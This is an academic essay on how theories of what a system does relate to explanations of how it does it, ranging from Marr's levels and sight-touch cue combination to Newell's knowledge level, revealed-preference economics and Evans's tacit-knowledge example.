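The vision scientist David Marr (1945–80) made the separation between task and mechanism into a general method. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr 1976) distinguished four levels at which the nervous system needs to be understood: the nature of a computation, the algorithm (step-by-step procedure) that carries it out, the mechanisms the algorithm relies on, and the hardware. In general, he thought, the problem determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. His later, better-known version has three levels, called computational theory, algorithm and implementation.

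A theory at the computational level describes what a system computes and why. A cash register, to use one of Marr's examples, computes sums because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, or on whether the customer pays for them together or in separate groups. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing, and someone who returns an item should get its price back. Multiplying the prices wouldn't meet these requirements, since a single free item would make the whole bill zero. This explanation applies whether the register works with gears or electronics.

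His theory of how vision begins has the same form. An edge in an image is a place where brightness changes sharply. For example, the brightness along a line might be 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. For each point except the two ends, the calculation adds the brightness of the two neighbours and subtracts twice the brightness of the point itself. The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the edge lies where they change from positive to negative. The full theory uses much the same calculation in two dimensions, after a slight blurring of the image to remove fine detail that might produce false edges.

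The formula ∇²G ∗ I describes a filter that blurs an image I with G and uses ∇² to measure how the brightness changes around each point. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, compared this formula with a piece of retina, which he believed did roughly the same thing, and a silicon chip that a colleague had built to do it. He said all three are similar at the most general level of description. An engineer could use the formula to predict the chip's output for any image, but would learn nothing from it about the chip's wiring.

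Marr thought the computational theory was "rather independent" of the other levels but not sufficient on its own. Edelman, a later commentator on his method, agrees that a complete explanation of a visual ability has to address every level. But he thinks a clear hypothesis about the computation is especially important at the start of a project, because researchers can use it to work out what to look for at the other levels.

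### Combining sight and touch

People often see an object while they are holding it, so they can judge its size by both sight and touch. Ernst (2006) lists two advantages of having both. If one sense fails, the other can replace it, and an estimate that uses both can be more reliable than one from either alone. How should an agent combine the two senses to get the most reliable estimate?

Suppose each sense gives an estimate that is right on average but varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and that the errors of the two senses are independent. Let σ_V be the standard deviation of the visual estimate and σ_H that of the estimate from touch (the H stands for "haptic"). If the agent gives the visual estimate a weight w and the other a weight 1 − w, the variance of the result is

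w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_H².

With standard deviations of 1 for sight and 2 for touch, this becomes w² + 4(1 − w)²:

| Weight on sight | Variance of the combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (touch alone) | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 (sight alone) | 1.00 |

A simple average is worse than ignoring touch altogether. The best weight is 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.8, better than either sense can achieve alone. In general, the best weight on sight and the variance that results are

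w_V = σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²)

σ_VH² = σ_V²σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²).

People might not combine their senses this way, so Marc Ernst and Martin Banks ran an experiment to find out, which they published in 2002. Four observers judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm tall, which they could see, feel, or both. The bar was virtual. Observers saw it through stereo glasses in a mirror that hid their hand, and two devices pushed back against the finger and thumb when these reached its edges. The experimenters could therefore make the bar look one height and feel another. They could also make sight less reliable by randomly shifting the dots that formed the image nearer or further away.

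They first measured each sense separately by asking observers which of two bars was taller. The threshold is the difference in height at which an observer answers correctly 84% of the time, and it is proportional to the standard deviation of the observer's estimate. For touch, the threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height. For sight, it rose from about 4% with a clear image to about 20% with the noisiest one. With these rounded figures, the formula gives a predicted weight on sight of about 0.82 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest.

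To measure the actual weights, the experimenters used bars whose visible and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. If a bar looks 58 mm tall but feels 52 mm tall, and an observer judges it equal to an ordinary bar of 56.8 mm, the weight on sight is (56.8 − 52) / (58 − 52) = 0.8. The observers never noticed the conflict. Their weights were close to the predicted ones and shifted gradually from sight towards touch as the image got noisier. Because the noise level changed unpredictably between trials, they must have adjusted the weights during the one second they saw each bar.

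An observer who relied on whichever sense was better at the time would also switch from sight to touch, but would never do better with both senses than with the better one alone. The formula predicts an improvement from using both, which is largest when sight and touch are about equally reliable. If both have a threshold of 8.5%, the threshold for the two together should be 8.5/√2, or about 6%. The observers' thresholds with both senses were close to these predictions too. The test was demanding because Ernst and Banks had obtained the numbers for their predictions from tests of each sense alone and couldn't adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

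The theory doesn't specify how the nervous system combines visual and felt estimates of height, or imply that the brain calculates any variances. Ernst and Banks suggested that some neurons might respond most strongly to particular visible heights and others to particular felt heights. A noisy image would spread the activity over more of the visual neurons. If the brain multiplied the two patterns of activity together, the peak of the result would automatically lie closer to the more reliable estimate. Their measurements didn't test this possible mechanism.

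Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the result from size to shape. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that adults combine sight and touch almost optimally when the seen and felt objects are in the same place, but less well when they are apart. This makes sense if the task is to judge a single object, because things in different places are usually different objects.

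Young children don't fit the theory. In 2008 Monica Gori and colleagues reported that children under about eight let one sense dominate, even when it was much less precise than the other. They relied on touch to judge size and on sight to judge orientation. With the standard deviations in the table, a child who judged size by touch alone would have a variance of 4 instead of 0.8. Gori and colleagues suggested that children may be using one sense to calibrate the other while their bodies are still growing. If so, they could be doing something useful other than the task the formula describes.

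### Knowledge and goals

Each theory so far concerns one task. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to describe almost any intelligent agent. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as its circuits and its program. Newell argued that there is another level above the program, at which an agent has only goals, knowledge and a body that can perform certain actions. A single law, the principle of rationality, connects them: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

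Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality, that an agent chooses actions it knows will lead to its goals. Two things limit an observer's freedom to explain any behaviour by ascribing the right knowledge afterwards. The knowledge is about the agent's surroundings, which the observer can usually examine too. Goals also tend to be stable, so an observer can infer them from some actions and use them to predict others. Someone who has arranged to meet a friend at a restaurant, and thinks the friend knows where it is, can predict without knowing how the friend finds her way that she will turn up there.

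Programmers also talk like this when they say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know the rule about repeated positions. Newell took this to mean that the program as it stands wouldn't select the right move however much more processing it did. The programmers are describing what the program can do, and needn't have traced the calculation that led to the draw.

The principle doesn't always single out one action. If several actions would achieve a goal, Newell regarded them all as acceptable, and if only one of them would also achieve a second goal, he expected the agent to choose that one. But goals can conflict. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess's lover has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to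 him which door to open, but the story ends without revealing her choice. An observer who knew everything she knew still couldn't predict it, because she wanted him to live but didn't want a rival to have him. Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because there are whole ranges of behaviour it can't describe.

The theory also attributes too much knowledge to people. According to the principle, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so a student who has just read a set of axioms should know every theorem that follows from them. The theory is equally poor at predicting whether someone will remember a phone number they have just looked up. It is much better at predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures. Newell observed that in everyday life we combine the theory with a few facts about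 processing, such as that people forget things and reason badly under stress.

Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a chess computer's moves by treating it as rational, is very similar to Newell's knowledge level. Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but that Dennett treated the levels as dependent on the observer. Newell held that the knowledge level really exists, and that this was a scientific claim that could turn out to be wrong.

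Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, complained that Dennett had given no clear criterion for when an observer is entitled to take this stance towards an animal, and offered one. Suppose an animal makes movement R whenever it meets smell S. S usually comes from leopards, and R usually gets the animal away from them. An observer could say that the animal avoids leopards when it has evidence of them, or just that S produces R. Bennett thought that if both explanations cover the same cases, the observer should prefer the second, because it uses more basic concepts.

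An observer can vary the situation to test whether the generalisation about leopards covers the same cases as the one about S and R. The observer can replace the leopard's smell with a sound or a footprint, or arrange things so that the animal must climb or keep still to escape. If the animal still does something suitable, perhaps after a few trials to learn, the generalisation about leopards holds where the one about S and R fails. Bennett allowed explanations by goals only when they unite cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers.

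An observer also needs a reason to expect a generalisation about goals to hold in situations quite unlike those already tried. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in a discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay by jbkjr. He argued that even if treating a system as rational has predicted its behaviour perfectly so far, this alone doesn't show that it will keep doing so in very different circumstances. jbkjr replied that we can require the predictions to hold in new circumstances too, but agreed that to expect this we need further assumptions, for example about how the system works or how it learned. In the case of Friedman's firms, competition gives economists a reason to expect profitable behaviour in markets like those the firms have survived in, but much less reason to expect it in a sudden crisis.

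### Inner and outer environments

Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) explains both why these theories work and where they stop working. Simon divided any system adapted to a purpose into an inner environment (what it is made of and how it is organised) and an outer environment (its surroundings). If the system is well adapted, knowing its goals and surroundings is often enough to predict what it will do. Many Arctic animals are white, for example, and someone could have predicted this from the snow, knowing little about the animals except that they hunt or hide from one another by sight and that natural selection has adapted them to their surroundings.

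Very different inner environments can serve the same purpose, as they do in birds and aeroplanes, so good performance reveals little about them. Simon noted that a bridge in normal use is simply a fairly smooth, level surface for vehicles, and that we learn about the physical properties of its materials only when it is overloaded. Similarly, as long as an electric motor reverses whenever a machine requires it to, we learn only what the machine requires. We start to learn about the motor itself when it can't reverse quickly enough.

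Simon thought human problem solving was much the same, and illustrated it with a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5.

There are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, far too many for a person to try. But the right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column is L + L + 1, so R is odd. In the left-hand column, R is 5 plus something, so R is 7 or 9. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again, so E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9, which leaves 7 for R.

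These inferences depend on the arithmetic, so by watching someone make them we learn about the puzzle and perhaps about the person's strategy. We learn more about the person when they forget the carried 1 or lose track of which digits are left. Simon thought an observer might detect the limits of a person's memory from such mistakes, but would be unlikely to learn anything specific about their neurons.

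Theories that leave out the mechanism depend on the agent being well adapted to the task. The theorist needs some reason to expect this, such as natural selection, training, competition or good design. The theorist also has to identify the right task. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had actually learned to get carrots by responding to people's head movements. Finally, the task has to be definite enough for the theorist to work out what doing it well would involve. Kirsh thought this was feasible for vision and muscular coordination but doubted that it was for deliberation, because almost anything might be relevant to a decision.

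The agent also has to be operating within its limits. The sentence about the rat overloads a listener's memory much as a heavy lorry overloads a weak bridge. A theory of the task can't predict at what point this will happen, so the theorist has to measure the limits separately or learn something about the inner environment. Ernst and Banks measured the limits, which in their case were the noise in each sense. Their theory predicts how well a person can do given that noise, but not how much noise there will be.

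Even when the theory succeeds, it explains what the agent does and why, but not how. This is because the agent is well adapted. The closer it comes to doing exactly what the task requires, the less its behaviour depends on its mechanism, and the less an observer can learn about the mechanism from that behaviour.

### Terms that narrow behaviourists can't use

These theories describe no mechanism, but they all use terms that narrow behaviourism excludes. Chomsky's speakers know rules, Newell's agents have knowledge and goals, and Dennett's have beliefs and desires. In Marr's theory, parts of the visual system compute something for a purpose. Ernst and Banks's observers have two inner estimates of a bar's height. Even Friedman, who didn't think billiard players know the formulas, described them as if they did.

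A behaviourist might try to remove these terms and keep the predictions. Friedman showed how to begin with another of his hypotheses, that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't seek anything, and he noted that we could replace the hypothesis with a list of rules about how dense the leaves will be on a tree in an open field, on a northern slope surrounded by other trees, and so on. But the hypothesis would summarise the list, however long it became, and indicate which features matter in a new situation, for which the list alone gives no prediction.

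The sight-and-touch theory looks easier to translate, since each standard deviation is proportional to a threshold that the experimenter can measure. If T_V, T_H and T_VH are the thresholds for sight, touch and both together, the theory implies that

1/T_VH² = 1/T_V² + 1/T_H².

This equation describes only how people respond to bars in three conditions, so a narrow behaviourist could accept it. But Ernst and Banks derived it by assuming that an observer has two noisy estimates and combines them as accurately as possible. They gave no feedback during the experiment, so the observers can't have learned the weights there by being rewarded for right answers. A behaviourist could suggest that earlier experience with solid objects had rewarded accurate judgements, which may well be true. However, predicting these particular thresholds also requires working out how accurate a judgement based on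 two noisy estimates can be.

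## Whether an outside theory explains or only predicts

Theories of competence can seem to restate what they are supposed to explain. In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep, and they applaud when he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Similarly, someone who asks why the stranger's chess program beats grandmasters and is told that it is very good at chess might reasonably feel that this explains nothing.

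The student's answer has some content, since it implies that the opium put the patients to sleep, rather than the late hour or the wine they took it with. Similarly, if the program won because it is good at chess, it didn't win by luck. But this doesn't help someone who already knows that the program is good and wants to know why.

In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins (2000) thinks the objection applies to every law of behaviour. According to the law of effect, animals repeat actions that bring rewards. Cummins asks whether this law explains why a pigeon pecks a key more often when pecking brings food, or only restates the fact in more general terms. He notes that psychologists usually call their laws "effects", and that an effect is something to explain. If he is right, narrow behaviourists have the same problem as anyone who explains success by competence.

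Accurate predictions don't solve the problem. In the 19th century, Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off,

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4),

in units of a ten-billionth of a metre. For n = 3 it gives 6562, which is a red line in hydrogen's spectrum, and for n = 4 it gives 4861, a blue-green one. Nobody thinks the formula explains why the lines are there. People also predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and Cummins says his explanation didn't improve the predictions. Explanation without prediction is possible too. Someone who has the full table for a coin machine can explain everything it does, but can't predict what the next coin will do without knowing the machine's current state.

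In *Re: What Is Behaviour?*, a message to a psychology student, Harnad (1996) concluded that behaviourism can't explain any capacity, including the capacity to learn from rewards, because explaining a capacity requires hypotheses about what goes on inside. A black-box theory may include such hypotheses. Whether they make it explanatory depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers have given several answers. The theory of how people combine sight and touch is a good test case for these answers. It predicts that people who judge a bar's height by both senses will give more weight to the less noisy one, and how much more.

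### Parts and activities

Mechanists think that to explain what a system does, we have to describe its parts and how they work together. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains something only if elements of the model plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism. Otherwise, the model just redescribes what needs explaining.

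This rules out fewer outside theories than critics suppose, as Siegel and Craver show in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. In their example, a girl called Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If the air in the balloon warms from 20°C to 60°C (293 to 333 kelvin) at constant pressure, it expands by 333/293 − 1, or about 14%. Siegel and Craver agree that the law and the hairdryer together explain why the balloon popped, without any reference to molecules. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states precisely that they do. Explaining that requires the molecules, which move faster when heated and hit the walls harder.

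They make the same distinction for theories of perception like the one about sight and touch. The theory can use the clarity of the image to explain why someone judged a particular bar to be about as tall as it looked, rather than as short as it felt. It can't explain why people weight their senses by reliability, because that is what it describes. That explanation could come from how children develop, from evolution, or from how neurons combine the two signals.

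Still, a mechanistic explanation doesn't need many details. The philosopher James Woodward had defended network models of memory that leave out most facts about neurons. Siegel and Craver reply that if such a model correctly represents how the memory mechanism is organised, it does explain memory, though incompletely. By this standard, the sight-and-touch theory might explain a little after all. In that theory, an observer makes two separate estimates and then combines them. If the nervous system is organised that way, the theory describes part of the mechanism, even though all the evidence for it came from outside.

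Other philosophers reject the mechanists' requirement. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some mathematical models of neurons explain without meeting it. She draws on Robert Batterman's idea of a minimal model, which explains why systems with different details behave alike by showing that the details make no difference. A full list of one neuron's parts wouldn't explain this shared behaviour. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a related case from computational neuroscience.

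Some of the disagreement is about what mechanists believe. Ross takes Kaplan and Craver to hold that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant details, but Siegel and Craver deny that the requirement implies this. Siegel and Craver also think the complaint about dormitive virtues is hard to dispute, because redescribing a regularity doesn't explain it. A defender of minimal models can agree, and answer that showing which details are irrelevant does more than redescribe the regularity.

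### Simpler capacities

Cummins thinks that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or speaking a language, and that they can often do so without identifying parts. They analyse a capacity into simpler ones and show how exercising these in the right order amounts to exercising the original. For example, a person can multiply 27 by 32 on paper because they can multiply single digits, carry, write 54 and 810 in the right columns, and add them to get 864. As far as anyone knows, these are capacities of the whole person, not of separate parts of the brain.

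Cummins thinks an analysis explains more if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, and if they fit together in a complex way. Unlike the statement that the program is good at chess, the theory that it can list the legal moves, work out the likely replies and compare the resulting positions is an analysis, because a process could do each of these things without being good at chess.

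By these standards, the theory of sight and touch is a modest explanation. It breaks the capacity to judge a bar's height down into the capacities to estimate it by sight, estimate it by touch, and average the two estimates with suitable weights. Averaging is a simple capacity of a different kind, but the other two are themselves capacities to judge height. The theory explains why people do better with both senses than with one, but not why each sense is as accurate as it is.

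Mechanists can object that an analysis may describe one way of doing a task while the agent uses another. For example, a machine could multiply 27 by 32 by adding up thirty-two 27s. Cummins accepts that a complete theory must eventually show how the system realises the simplest capacities, and that without this we have no reason to think the analysis is right for that system.

This last concession seems too strong. If a child often answers 44 to 27 × 2, she has probably forgotten to carry the 1 from 14, which is evidence that she uses the written method. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, defends analyses like Cummins's more firmly. He extends Craver's standards for good mechanistic explanations to other kinds of model, and argues that analyses of capacities can meet those standards without naming any components.

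### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward thinks a theory explains an outcome if it correctly implies how intervening on the outcome's causes would have changed it. This rules out mere correlations. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but smashing the barometer won't prevent one. Siegel and Craver quote him as saying that a model that meets this condition explains "even if it fails to be mechanistic".

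The sight-and-touch theory meets this standard well, because it correctly predicted what happened when Ernst and Banks made the image noisier. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, who applies Woodward's account to psychology, thinks theories of perception can also explain by implying what would happen if someone altered a psychological state. In this experiment, Ernst and Banks altered the noise in the visual estimate by changing the image.

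This account also helps narrow behaviourists. If an experimenter rewards pecks at one key more often, a pigeon pecks it more, and the matching law implies roughly how much more. So on this account the law explains the change, although Cummins would say that the law itself needs explaining. But some theories hold under more interventions than others. In the rubber-band experiment, the hypothesis about the subject's goal still holds when the experimenter changes the bands, but the law relating the two hands doesn't. The hypothesis therefore explains more, regardless of whether goals are inner or outer.

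Saying that a chess program won because it is good at chess explains little, since it implies little except that a worse program would probably have lost. A theory would explain more if it implied how much worse the program would play with half as much time, or in positions with no queens.

Craver and other mechanists accept Woodward's account of how causes explain events, but they object that it doesn't cover the relation between a whole and its parts, and that extending it is harder than it looks. For instance, removing a brain region might stop people from completing memories only because the operation made a neighbouring region swell. Intervening on the region would then change the capacity without explaining anything about how memory works. Woodward suggested to Siegel and Craver that facts about the mechanism are among the conditions that must hold for a generalisation to be true. The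 generalisation would still be explanatory under those conditions, but someone who wants to know why it holds would have to look at the mechanism.

### Some cause or other

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed another way for a theory to explain without describing the mechanism. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. One molecule broke the glass by striking a weak point, but if it had missed, another would very likely have broken the glass soon after. The temperature of the water explains the crack because it ensured that some molecule or other would break the glass. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that suitable events happen in the hardware without being one of them.

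This requires the higher-level property to ensure that a cause is present. The colour of the flask doesn't ensure this, so it explains nothing. The low noise in a clear image probably does ensure that some process in the observer's nervous system will shift the judgement towards sight. That process may involve different neurons in different people, or in the same person on different days, so someone who traced it in a single case might miss what the cases have in common.

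Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend higher-level explanations with the example of a cat that comes into the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. It is far easier to explain this by saying that the cat believes there is food in the kitchen and wants to eat than by tracing the signals from its nose through its brain to its legs. If the cat then gets evidence that the food will be in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead, but we would hardly know how to begin adjusting the account of its neurons.

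Opium's dormitive virtue also ensures that some cause of sleep is present, because that is what "dormitive virtue" means. To accept the water's temperature as an explanation but reject the dormitive virtue, we must also require that people can identify the explanatory property without relying on the effect it explains. Anyone can measure the water's temperature without waiting for the flask to crack. Competence can meet this condition if we infer it from one set of tasks and use it to explain success at others. The theory of sight and touch clearly meets it, because Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately before they tested the two together.

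### Economics without psychology

Economists have argued over the same question for decades. In 1938 Paul Samuelson founded the theory of revealed preference, which starts from what people choose and makes no claims about what they feel. Its most radical defenders today are the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). As Dietrich and List summarise them, they make three claims:

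- Only people's choices are evidence for or against an economic theory.
- The content of a theory consists entirely of what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory.
- A theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between £25 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing. Her choice fits a utility function u(x) = √x, since √25 = 5 and half of √100 is also 5. The function is concave, meaning each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, and economists call such a person risk-averse. The function predicts that she will also be indifferent between £100 for certain and a coin toss for £400 or nothing. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer say that nobody can find out how risk-averse someone is "through a physiological examination".

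Neuroscientists have linked much risk-averse behaviour to fear and to the amygdala, a part of the brain. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, the slides for a talk, Pesendorfer asks whether this claim or the economic one about concave utility is truer. He answers that it depends on the discipline, because "risk aversion" is a different abstraction in each. Economic models assume nothing about the brain, so he thinks evidence about the brain can't refute them.

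Gul and Pesendorfer take some psychological phenomena into account. Pesendorfer, for example, discusses David Kreps's model of people who like to keep their options open. Suppose a woman has an even chance of winning a prize. An expensive car would be worth 10 to her if she wins and −6 if she doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. Committing now to the car is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2, and committing to buying nothing is worth 0. Waiting until she knows whether she has won is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. An economist can detect her taste for flexibility by offering her the chance to commit, without asking what is on her mind.

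Pesendorfer objects to psychology in a theory when it makes no difference to the choices the theory allows. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people compare what they get with what they expected, and feel a loss when they give something up. Pesendorfer's slides state that for a finite set of options, a version of this theory allows exactly the same choices as a theory in which people compare options in pairs, not always consistently. If theories are equivalent whenever they allow the same choices, the feeling of loss adds nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin would disagree, because they think people do feel the loss, and that this matters for whether their choices are good for them.

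### Preferences as real states

Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer have repeated the mistakes of behaviourist psychology. Scientists often acquire new kinds of evidence, as physicists did when they detected the Higgs boson, so economists have no reason to limit their evidence to choices forever. Even if they did, a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists use broken pots to find out how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason to assume in advance that people maximise anything, since they might follow simpler rules, such as taking the first option that is good enough.

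Their positive argument is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists believe in quarks for this reason. The best economic theories require something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs, and playing such a role is at least part of what it is to be a mental state. So economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

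One might object that using a theory doesn't require believing all of it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks scientists can accept a theory because it is right about everything observable, and suspend judgement about the rest. Friedman's hypothesis about leaves seeking sunlight raises another difficulty, because nobody concludes from its success that leaves have desires. Dietrich and List could answer that biologists have a better theory of leaves, while nobody has a better theory of shoppers that doesn't mention what they want. This is a good answer, but it makes the reality of preferences depend on there being no such theory.

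They don't claim that every detail of an economic model is real. For example, 3√x + 7 fits the woman's choices about the coin tosses exactly as well as √x, and most economists would say there is no fact about which is correct. They also don't want to replace economics with neuroscience. They think Gul and Pesendorfer have a case for a "brainless economics" but mistake it for a case for leaving out the mind as well.

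Dietrich and List discuss an example from Amartya Sen to show that the dispute matters in practice. At a dinner party, a guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. If the large one is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. He is being polite, but his choices don't show whether he cares about politeness itself, wants people to think well of him, or follows a rule against taking the biggest. Dietrich and List would look for other evidence, including what he says about his reasons.

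Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that a guest who only wants to impress people will take the large apple when nobody can see him, and that this is also a choice. They don't count theories that disagree about that choice as equivalent, so they can allow that one is right and the other wrong. The example counts against an economist who looks only at recorded choices, but against Gul and Pesendorfer only if some theories agree about every possible choice and still differ about something real. The feeling of loss in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory may be such a difference.

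Other economists have questioned whether economics can limit its evidence to choices. Econlib (2006) agrees that a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but says Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics and psychology just as unrelated by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already uses other evidence, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general procedure for observing choices. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* objects that Gul and Pesendorfer dismiss some facts about how people process information as irrelevant to economics and arbitrarily keep others.

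The most recent challenge, from Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky's *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024), concerns welfare when choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious. They borrow an example from Kőszegi and Rabin about Norma, who has to divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally, because she would hate to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Secretly, she wishes someone else would take over and give it all to her. Asking her whether she would like that doesn't help, because saying yes would make her responsible again. Bernheim and colleagues therefore combine evidence from choices with people's reports of their well-being.

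Pesendorfer's slides already contain an answer to such cases: economists define welfare by choice, and evidence can't refute a definition. But then someone who wants to know what would make Norma happier needs a different definition and different evidence.

Critics also say that revealed preference is circular in the same way as the dormitive virtue, because it explains choices by preferences and defines preferences by choices. This is a fair criticism of "she chose the apple because she preferred it" if preferring the apple just means choosing it. But on Woodward's account, Gul and Pesendorfer can still explain a lot. If the price of apples rises and she buys fewer, a theory of her choices can explain the change by the price, whatever preferences are.

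### What a host can do with the theory

A host who only wants to predict which apple her guest will leave behind doesn't need to explain his choice. A record of what he took at other dinners may be enough.

If she wants him to take the large apple, she needs a theory that explains in Woodward's sense. She could test from outside whether he behaves differently when he is alone with the bowl, or when it contains several apples of the same size, and then arrange the bowl accordingly. A caterer with hundreds of guests can rely on an explanation of Jackson and Pettit's kind. Politeness will usually ensure that something in each guest's brain, whatever it is, stops them from taking the biggest apple, so the caterer can plan for polite people in general.

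A father who wants to teach his daughter the same manners needs an analysis like Cummins's. She has to notice which apple is biggest, remember that others haven't chosen yet, and hold back when she wants it. He can watch her to find out which of these she has trouble with, so an outside theory can help him too, if he has divided the task correctly.

If a patient who was always polite starts grabbing the biggest apple after a head injury, tests may show that he still notices which apple is biggest and still knows the rule against taking it, but can no longer hold back. From this, a neurologist can learn what the damaged mechanism used to do, but she will probably need a brain scan to find out which part of it is damaged.

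## Different processes behind the same behaviour

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it in advance. Even someone who knew everything an agent would ever do could still be unsure how it produces that behaviour or what it wants.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Two programs compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, which takes 99 additions. The other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050, and they also agree for any other positive whole number in place of 100.

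The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1937–2022) would have called these programs weakly equivalent, because they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Two systems are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. A program that looked up every total in a stored list, as Ned Block's imaginary machine looks up its replies in a conversation, would be only weakly equivalent to both programs.

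Pylyshyn thought that a psychological theory should be strongly equivalent to the person it describes, and that outside evidence such as timing and mistakes could help to show whether it is. If the user enters 200 instead of 100, the program that adds takes about twice as long, while the one that multiplies takes hardly any longer. An answer of 10,100 for an input of 100 suggests that the program multiplied 100 by 101 but didn't halve the result.

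If we count response time as part of the output, the two programs were never weakly equivalent. But a programmer could make the faster program wait before answering so that the times matched, and the observer would then have to find something else to measure.

### Two theories of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans (1946–80) thought that the way people learn and lose a language might provide evidence that their fluent speech does not. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, details Evans's example, a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John, the predicate *F* means "is bald", and *Fa* means that John is bald.

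One theory of this language lists the meaning of every sentence, and so has 100 axioms. Another has 21 axioms. Ten state what the names refer to, ten state what the predicates apply to, and the last states that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Three of these together imply that *Fa* is true if John is bald. The two theories give the same meaning to every sentence, so both fit a speaker who understands all 100 sentences.

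A beginner who had learned only ten well-chosen sentences, which together contain all twenty words, might go on to understand the other 90. We would expect this if the speaker had learned the words separately, but not if they had memorised each sentence separately. Forgetting would provide similar evidence. A speaker who has forgotten what *a* refers to should have trouble with all ten sentences that contain it. If a speaker had memorised the whole list and forgot ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is about 1 in 866 billion.

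Evans took such evidence about learning and loss to be about causes. On his view, the theory with 21 axioms describes a speaker with 20 inner states, one for each word, and two of these states help to cause the speaker's understanding of any sentence. He thought neurophysiology would be decisive. Wright disagreed, because the evidence about learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological theory to accept. Wright had a point, since a scan might reveal 20 patterns of activity, but nobody would know that one of them corresponded to the word *a* without comparing it to what the speaker could understand.

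Patterns of loss can be misleading, however. The philosopher Martin Davies imagined a speaker who has memorised the whole list and stores it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which depend on two kinds of nutrient. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker forgets ten sentences containing the same name, as if they had forgotten a word. Davies proposed also looking at how speakers revise their understanding. A speaker who understands the language word by word, and discovers from one sentence that *a* refers to Harry, not John, should reinterpret the other nine sentences containing *a*. The speaker with the grid would correct only one cell. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, questions whether this test settles the matter, since someone might invent another odd mechanism that imitates the pattern of revision too.

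Wright accepted that the evidence Evans described would be significant. His main objection was that it could equally support the list of 100 meanings, combined with the hypothesis that a single brain state is involved in every sentence containing *a*. That hypothesis is about causes, not about what *a* means. So the evidence might show that the speaker's abilities divide up word by word without showing that the speaker knows any axioms.

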